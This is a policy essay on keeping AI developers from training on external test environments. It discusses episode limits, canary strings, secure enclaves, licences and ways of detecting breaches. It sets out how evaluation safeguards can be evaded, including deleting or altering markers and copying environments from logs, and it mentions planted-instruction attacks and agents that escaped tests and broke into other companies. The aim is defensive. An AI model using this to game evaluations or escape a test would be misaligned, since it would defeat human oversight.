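The limit also makes rare failures harder to find. By the 3/n rule used earlier, 1,146 independent episodes without a serious failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 in 380, and repeated attempts at the same task would provide even weaker evidence. A limit low enough to hinder training is therefore too low to reliably find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds. Red-teamers also need many attempts to refine an attack.

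### Copying an environment from what the agent sees

OccuBench tasks take an average of 16.2 tool calls, so a developer that logs 1,146 episodes collects about 18,600 responses from the environment. Hu and colleagues define each simulated workplace by its rules, its tools, its opening state and a description of what each item in that state means. The developer has the tool definitions before the first episode, because the agent can't act without them. The responses gradually reveal parts of the other three, and a language model can invent whatever is missing.

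The Qwen team built 4,000 workspaces from a small pool of recorded trajectories. For its tool-use experiment, it also used recorded trajectories to write summaries of the hidden state behind them, including database contents and permissions. To train the world model itself, the team took records of its own agents, removed the reasoning, and kept the actions and responses. At a company with a similar process, test sessions could accidentally end up in the training data if nobody separated them from ordinary logs.

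The copy doesn't have to contain the evaluator's actual orders or customers, because an agent can learn to handle refunds in any plausible shop. An evaluator can make copying harder by returning as little data as possible, such as one order at a time instead of a customer's whole history. This could also make a copy less useful for training, since the Qwen team found that training gains shrank when its simulator lacked a detailed initial state. But real shops return long, cluttered pages, so an agent that handles a tidy single order in the test may still fail in a real shop.

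A stronger protection is to keep trajectories from the developer, which requires running the model where the developer can't observe it. This blocks direct copying and imitation, but it also deprives the developer of the best evidence of what went wrong. Some of OccuBench's failures, for example, were caused by the simulator, which the scores alone could not show. The evaluator would have to check every failure itself and would need staff who understand both the environment and the agent.

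### New tasks and hidden markers

Changing the tasks between tests makes old logs less useful. SafeLife does this for training by generating levels that each appear only once. An evaluator could do the same for testing and keep the generator secret. Hu and colleagues' method would help, since it plans 16 separate sub-topics for each of 100 workplace scenarios. An evaluator could use four new sub-topics per scenario in each of four rounds.

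New tasks stop an agent from passing a refund test by memorising a particular order, but they don't stop it from learning how to handle refunds. In a simulated break-in, new tasks would measure the skill that the evaluator wanted to keep the agent from learning.

Changing tasks also makes results harder to compare. Suppose an agent passes 70% of one set of 382 tasks, and its next version takes a different set of the same size and difficulty. The difference between their scores has a 95% margin of about 6.5 percentage points, so the evaluator could easily miss an improvement of five points. If the new tasks are harder, the agent will seem to have gotten worse. Repeating some tasks in every round would help, though developers would eventually see those tasks many times.

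Marker strings, often called canary strings, reveal training after it has happened. The evaluator puts a long random string in the environment's files. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on the files or on a text that quotes them. Honest developers can also search for the string and remove the files before training. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prevent training, and a dishonest developer can delete it with one command.

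Reinforcement learning makes such markers less reliable because the update described earlier changes the probability of the agent's actions, while the agent only reads the environment's responses. An agent could practise in the shop for weeks without learning to reproduce a marker on the shop's pages. A world model trained to predict those pages would be more likely to reproduce it, unless the developer had removed it first.

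An evaluator could instead hide the marker in something the agent has to do. For example, the simulated shop might accept refunds only with an invented reason code. An agent that later tries the same code in an unrelated shop has probably trained in the first one or in a close copy. If each developer got a different code, the evaluator could also tell who leaked the environment. But the code makes the shop slightly less realistic. A developer who notices it can also change it in a copy, so a missing marker is weak evidence that nobody trained on the test.

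### Hardware that keeps both the model and the test private

Secure enclaves come closest to letting an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the test. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read what it is processing. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how one could run a safety test:

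1. The enclave starts from approved software and creates a pair of encryption keys.
2. The chip signs a statement identifying that software, which both sides check before they send anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and outputs one overall result.
5. It signs a record linking the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the record in a public log.

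The log also lets users check later that the model answering them is the one that took the test.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a test of this kind on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as evaluators. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the project's technical report, the test used an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud and private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, and OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test, reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. This removes the main weakness of hosted testing, which is that the developer can log the prompts sent to its model.

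Early prototypes were very slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of a small Llama model on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's figure is 21.7 times, but that matches the cost without an enclave. Compression also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%.

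Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have removed most of this penalty, although measurements vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that H100 chips lost 4–8% of their throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5–20.2% with many simultaneous requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on the newer B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in the lower figure. Even a 40% loss would be acceptable for a test of 1,146 episodes.

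Agreeing on a test may take more effort than running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used only public material, with the old GPT-2 as the model and five rows of biology questions as the data. The researcher wrote the test code using invented stand-ins for both, and the two organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. An agent environment with fifty simulated services would have far more code to review.

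These projects tested models on sets of questions. An agent test is harder to enclose because the environment also has to run inside the enclave, or in a second one connected to it. Otherwise, the agent's actions and the environment's responses would leave the protected area. If the environment is a large world model, it needs several graphics chips of its own. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple chips as a limit of the technology. Asad and Grunseid's measurements include encrypted traffic between chips, so this obstacle seems to be shrinking. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of such traffic could still reveal details of the model.

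Enclaves also require trust in the hardware. Intel (2025) acknowledged that researchers had extended an attack on encrypted memory to its newer server processors, using a device attached to the memory. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections, so it matters who has the machine. In the Gemini test, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. Nothing suggests that it tried to read the prompts, but an evaluator with a more dangerous test would have good reason to use a computer that the developer doesn't own. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but the test or the model can leak if any one enclave is breached.

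An enclave alone doesn't prevent training, since Asad and Grunseid ran both training and inference in theirs. In a double-blind test, both sides must approve the code, so the evaluator can block training by refusing code that updates the model. For the refund shop, the evaluator might approve a training program that rewards resistance to planted instructions. The developer would get back a safer agent without receiving the shop, which would preserve some of the safety benefit that evaluation-only access gives up. This wouldn't help with the simulated network, because the updated agent would keep the hacking skill after leaving the enclave.

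### Enough detail to repair a fault

A developer who learns only that an agent failed can delay its release but can't do much to repair it. The eight refund attempts from the first section show how repair and training both become easier as the evaluator releases more:

| What the evaluator releases | Repair this allows | Training this could help |
|---|---|---|
| Five of eight attempts passed | None in particular | Choosing between versions |
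| Two payments to a stranger, one refusal | Restricting the refund tool | Practice with planted instructions |
| A rewritten account of attempt 3 | Changing how the agent treats staff notices | A family of similar tasks |
| All eight trajectories | Tracing each fault to a step | Imitation, or a copy of the shop |

The second row contains no trajectory, but it is enough to direct a training program. OccuBench's results by industry can be used the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks overall, 77% in transport and only 53% in commerce, so a developer who wanted a higher score would know to generate more simulated shops. Once the evaluator has published the report, neither an enclave nor an episode limit can prevent developers from using the results to guide training.

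For the shop, the evaluator should usually accept that risk, because withholding the details would mostly delay the repair.

On the simulated network, a report that the agent broke into the first server but couldn't reach the second would show the developer what to train next. The people deciding whether to release the agent mainly need to know how far it got, and a few broad levels may be enough for that, so an enclave that outputs only the level suits this test well. The developer needs more detail when the test reveals a fault that needs repair, such as the agent attacking computers outside its assignment. The evaluator could try to reproduce that fault in a harmless setting, for instance one where the agent opens customer accounts it has no reason to touch, and give the developer those trajectories instead. The developer could then train the agent to respect limits without also training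 it to break into servers.

Where a harmless version isn't possible, the evaluator can release a few failed trajectories and stop using the tasks they came from. If it retired 20 of OccuBench's 382 tasks after every test, the set would last 19 rounds. Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, so replacing 20 would cost $4,000 to $40,000 per round.

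## Contracts, laws and independent evaluators

An evaluator has to show an agent something to test it, and the developer can use even a short report of the agent's faults to plan its next training run. The evaluator can still forbid uses that it can't prevent. A ban on training has to cover copies of the environment as well as the original, and it works only if someone can detect and penalize breaches. Companies and regulators wrote most existing rules for other purposes, so the rules are poorly suited to evaluation-only access.

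### Licences that restrict commerce

Waymo's *Waymax*, a free simulator for research on self-driving cars, comes with a "License Agreement for Non-Commercial Use". Training agents is one of its intended uses. The software calculates rewards and connects to standard reinforcement-learning programs, and its developers trained driving agents in it.

Waymax is designed to run on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, which have their own licence. The licence (Waymo, 2025) allows people to train models on the recordings for research, teaching and personal experiments. They may not use the models "in operation of a vehicle", in systems that serve customers or for other mainly commercial purposes. Waymo's example of a forbidden use is fine-tuning a model on the data and then deploying it in a system for customers. The licence does allow people to publish results on MLPerf, a public benchmark.

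This is almost the reverse of evaluation-only access. A university may train a driving agent for as long as it likes, but a carmaker that wants to check its own product before release probably needs a different licence. Torc's *Commercial Use Policy*, for another driving dataset, explicitly requires a commercial licence to "train, fine-tune, or validate" a model for a commercial product. Such terms make sense for a company that doesn't want to help its competitors, but they reduce the safety benefit of testing without restricting academic training.

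Waymo's licence is worth copying in one respect, which is that its restrictions also apply to models trained on the data. Anyone who shares such a model must pass the terms on. If someone then breaks them, the people who received the model from that person lose their rights to it and must delete it. An evaluation-only licence could likewise require a developer that trained an agent in the environment to delete that agent, which would be a far greater loss than having to return the environment.

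However, a licence binds only those who accept it. A clause against training on a simulated company network would restrain honest developers, but the criminal groups that cause most concern would download the network and ignore the clause. The network would also no longer be open source in the usual sense, because the standard definition doesn't allow restrictions on what people use the software for.

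### ARC Prize and the puzzles it sends to companies

*ARC Prize Verified* is the testing policy of the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems handle unfamiliar puzzles. It is a useful model because it covers an interactive environment, ARC-AGI-3, in which the system takes actions inside a game. In the first two versions of the test, the system fills in a grid.

The foundation divides its tasks by how secret they are. Anyone may use the public tasks for research and development. The foundation sends semi-private tasks to AI companies' servers to test their models, and it shows the private ones only to a few trusted parties. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes only the fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

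Companies whose models take the semi-private test must agree to zero data retention, meaning they keep none of the tasks. The policy also states that the test is "Not a Development Tool" and that companies shouldn't expect repeated feedback to help them improve a model. The foundation pays for one run at a time, up to $10,000, and doesn't give models web search because it could leak the tasks onto the internet.

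The policy bans keeping tasks and treats "targeting our evaluation sets" as a violation, but it doesn't explicitly forbid training. A company that keeps nothing can't copy the reserved games, but it can train on thousands of its own games that resemble the public ones. People could argue about whether this counts as targeting the reserved set. The ambiguity is tolerable for a test of general reasoning, and the foundation can respond with a new version of the test, which it releases about once a year. But a new version of the simulated network wouldn't remove the hacking skill an agent had already gained.

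The foundation also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models can overfit to the public tasks more easily, so if the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The foundation verifies an outside submission only if the two scores are within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where the two sets differ more in difficulty. These checks can catch only large leaks. If a system solves about half of 120 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so chance alone can produce a gap of more than 3 points. An agent that had seen some of the reserved games could also gain several points and stay within the 15-point limit.

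### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI, whose models are tested on it, owns most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned its 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

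The ban on training was less formal. A comment from Epoch in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* describes "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". A verbal agreement can be legally binding, but its terms are hard to prove later. It is unclear from Epoch's wording whether OpenAI could use the scores to choose between two versions of a model, or write similar problems and train on those. OpenAI's Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That assurance is broader than the agreement Epoch described, but outsiders had no direct way to check it.

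Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying for them. Epoch has since acknowledged that it should have been more open with them. Such secrecy makes a training ban harder to enforce, because people won't ask whether a company trained on a test if they don't know it has the answers.

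The 50 withheld solutions are a better safeguard than the promise, at least for mathematics, where a problem can be hard to solve even after you have seen it. OpenAI could still hire mathematicians to solve those problems. Withholding solutions would protect a simulated shop much less, since the agent can often see whether the refund went through. In January 2026, Our World in Data still described OpenAI as having exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

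### What the European code covers

The most relevant official rules are in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says a company may show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law, the AI Act. It also says the European Commission can enforce the Act from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall.

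Companies that sign the code promise not to keep or study the inputs or outputs of an outside evaluator's tests unless the evaluator has given "express permission". This rule appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It doesn't mention interactive environments but suits them well. In a test of the refund agent, the inputs include every page the shop returns, and the outputs include every action the agent takes. A company that followed the rule would have no trajectories to imitate and no record from which to rebuild the shop.

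Lessons can still reach the training team under this rule. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic as saying that external evaluations of its models run with zero-data-retention settings. It also reports that outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could reproduce them. To reproduce a finding, a company has to build something like the original test, and it then owns that version. This is a good way to repair a fault in a refund agent, but an evaluator whose test simulates a break-in would have to leave more out of its summary.

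The code is much weaker on a company's tests of its own models. The glossary in its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "preventing use of test data in training", for example by respecting marker strings, as one of many ways a company may show that its results are accurate. A company could therefore train an agent in a simulated network, test it on newly generated networks and satisfy the provision, because the test result would be accurate and the provision does not limit the agent's capabilities.

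It is also unclear whether "test data" includes a simulator. The phrase most naturally means questions and answers. The drafters also had a term for a simulator, "model evaluation environment", which they used elsewhere in the same glossary but not here.

Signatories must also prepare a detailed description of their evaluations and results, which could help an investigator. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request and keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The glossary suggests that a company can show its results are reproducible by securely releasing the evaluation environment to the AI Office, which could then rerun a suspicious test.

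The duty to report serious incidents probably wouldn't apply to spoiling somebody else's test by secretly training on it, unless that led to one of the harms the duty covers. These include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches, with reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company, as several did in 2026, the incident might have to be reported within five days.

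Government guidance on evaluations is less useful for writing a training ban. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published best practices for automated evaluations. These practices deal mostly with capability tests, in formats such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and don't cover how evaluators should build their own tests.

### Who should hold the environment

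A developer that holds the environment can rerun a failed episode the same afternoon and repair the agent. It can also start training on the environment without outsiders noticing. This may be fine for the refund shop, since earlier estimates suggested that training on its attacks does more good than harm. But the developer is the worst party to hold the network, because it gains the most from misuse and controls all the evidence.

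A paid contractor can keep the environment on its own machines, but it may depend on the developer's money. The EU code defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A single fee might not create dependence, but a supplier such as Halluminate, which earns its money from AI developers, would struggle to meet the definition. It would also have a commercial reason to sell the environment for training once the testing contract ended.

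A non-profit can avoid the second problem if it doesn't sell environments. The ARC Prize Foundation takes donations from AI companies, so it has rules to limit their influence. It names all donors and gives them no special access to reserved tasks. Staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. An academic panel reviews the policy, but not every result.

Independent evaluators have limited capacity. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is too small to test every model. It normally expects a commercial service to have revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify for its main leaderboard, partly because such companies have customers who would notice if a model had merely overfitted to the test. This filter is sensible for a leaderboard, but in a safety test it would exclude the small teams that are least able to build their own environment.

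A government institute doesn't need customers and can, at least in principle, keep dangerous material secret. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, argues that independent evaluators should be free of conflicts of interest even when choosing which risks to examine. It also sees itself as a constructive partner and says developers can improve their safeguards after feedback on particular attacks. So developers can learn even from an independent government evaluator, which still has to decide how much detail to release.

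I think a government institute is best placed to hold the simulated network, though I have some reservations. Its government may also employ hackers who would like a better agent to help them. Foreign developers may refuse to hand over a model for the same reason. They would trust a well-funded non-profit more easily, but it would probably be less able to protect the network from theft.

### Proving a breach

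An evaluator would most likely become suspicious because an agent's score rose faster than expected. The evaluator could then compare the agent's results on tasks the developer had seen with its results on matching tasks that only the evaluator had seen.

FrontierMath's withheld solutions allow this kind of comparison. Suppose a model solves 45% of the 250 problems for which its developer has solutions, and 30% of the other 50. The gap is 15 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 14, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. With 250 withheld solutions, the margin would be about 8. To prove a breach this way, an evaluator has to reserve a large part of an expensive test and know that the two parts are equally difficult.

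The comparison detects memorised answers well but is poor at detecting new skills, which are the main worry with the simulated network. Suppose an agent breaks into 20% of a reserved set of networks. Its developer copies the set and trains the agent on the copy. The agent now breaks into 60% of the reserved networks and 55% of new ones. The gap is only 5 points, even though training nearly tripled the agent's success on networks it had never seen. An evaluator could point to the size of the improvement, but the developer could attribute it to a larger model or to its own training environments.

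Marker strings can be stronger evidence, provided each one is unique. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, several leading models can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, an early collection of tests for language models. But many other benchmarks included the same string in their own markers, and it appeared in blog posts about evaluations, so a model that can reproduce it may never have seen a BIG-bench task.

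The best evidence is in the developer's training records, which normally show which environments the agent used during reinforcement learning and how many episodes it completed in each. If a contract allows 1,146 test episodes and the records show half a million in a shop with the same invented customers, the developer will have trouble giving an innocent explanation. The contract would have to require the developer to delete its records of the test but keep its training records, because deleting both would leave nothing to inspect.

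Few developers will let an evaluator read their training records, which reveal some of their most valuable secrets. An inspector bound to confidentiality could read them and report only whether any training run had used the environment or a copy of it. Someone already working inside the company would be well placed to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to embedded outside evaluators. To help enforce evaluation-only access, these evaluators would need to search training records as well as test finished models, because a model's parameters contain no list of the environments it trained in. They would also need to know which environments were off limits and be free to report a breach without the company's approval.

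Likewise, the 2026 audit laws in California and Illinois can help enforce a training ban only to the extent that auditors may examine how a company trained its models. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its published safety plan could miss a breach of the ban.

### What a breach would cost

The penalties in these rules range from public embarrassment to the loss of a model:

| Rule | Who could detect a breach | Consequence |
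|---|---|---|
| Waymo's dataset licence | Waymo, mostly from models that others publish or deploy | Loss of the licence; deletion of the data and, in some cases, of models |
| ARC Prize Foundation's policy | The foundation, from scores and its audits of submitted code | Removal of results, public notice, exclusion from future tests |
| FrontierMath agreement | Epoch, from the withheld solutions | None in Epoch AI's public account |
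| EU code of practice | The AI Office, from documents it requests | Information requests, access to the model or a recall, if the company has broken the AI Act |

Exclusion from a leaderboard may deter a company that wants the publicity of a high score, but not one that wants the capability and is willing to keep quiet about how it got it.

How well a penalty deters a breach depends on the chance of detection. Suppose secret training in the simulated network is worth $10 million to a developer, and the chance that someone will detect and prove it is 10%. The penalty has to exceed $100 million to make the training unprofitable. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough. A right of inspection can therefore deter a breach as much as a fivefold increase in the penalty.

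Ordinary contract damages would usually be far too small because they compensate the environment's owner only for its own loss. If a breach spoiled a test the size of OccuBench, with 382 tasks at $2,000 each, a replacement would cost about $764,000. If the breach also made an agent better at attacks and the agent later damaged a hospital, those damages wouldn't cover the hospital's loss, because the hospital isn't a party to the contract. The owner and the developer could agree on a much larger sum in advance, but English and American courts may refuse to enforce an amount out of proportion to the loss the contract protects against. For a dangerous environment, a public regulator is therefore better placed to enforce the rules than the owner, because it can act on behalf of outsiders. Requiring the developer to delete the agent would also be more effective than damages because it would take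 away what the developer gained.

### When the testing and training teams share an owner

All of these penalties apply only when one organisation breaks a promise to another. Often the same company owns the test, the agent and the training program, and it can't sue itself. The European rule about storing inputs and outputs doesn't apply either, because it protects only external evaluations.

Such a company can still restrict access. The testing team could keep the environment on machines that the training program can't reach, and a manager who isn't responsible for the release date could approve any exceptions. An embedded evaluator or auditor could later check the record of approvals. But a chief executive who is losing to a competitor can overrule that manager or change the rule. The arrangement mainly prevents accidents, such as a test's transcripts ending up in ordinary training data,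 and makes deliberate misuse harder to hide.

Completely separating the teams would also be a mistake in some cases. It would have prevented OpenAI from turning its capability tasks into the attacks that helped train GPT-5.6. A company could let its training team use most of the attacks in the refund shop and give a few families of attacks to an outside evaluator to keep. It could then measure real improvement, and it could not train on the reserved attacks even if it changed its mind. The company should keep its training team out of the simulated network entirely and give an outside evaluator control of that environment as early as possible.

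The engineers who run the training are the people most likely to notice a secret breach. The EU code includes protection from retaliation for workers who give the authorities well-founded information about serious risks from a company's models. An engineer who finds reserved break-in tasks in a training run could reasonably rely on this protection, but it probably wouldn't cover one who finds reserved refund tasks, because a spoiled test of customer service is hard to present as a risk to the public.
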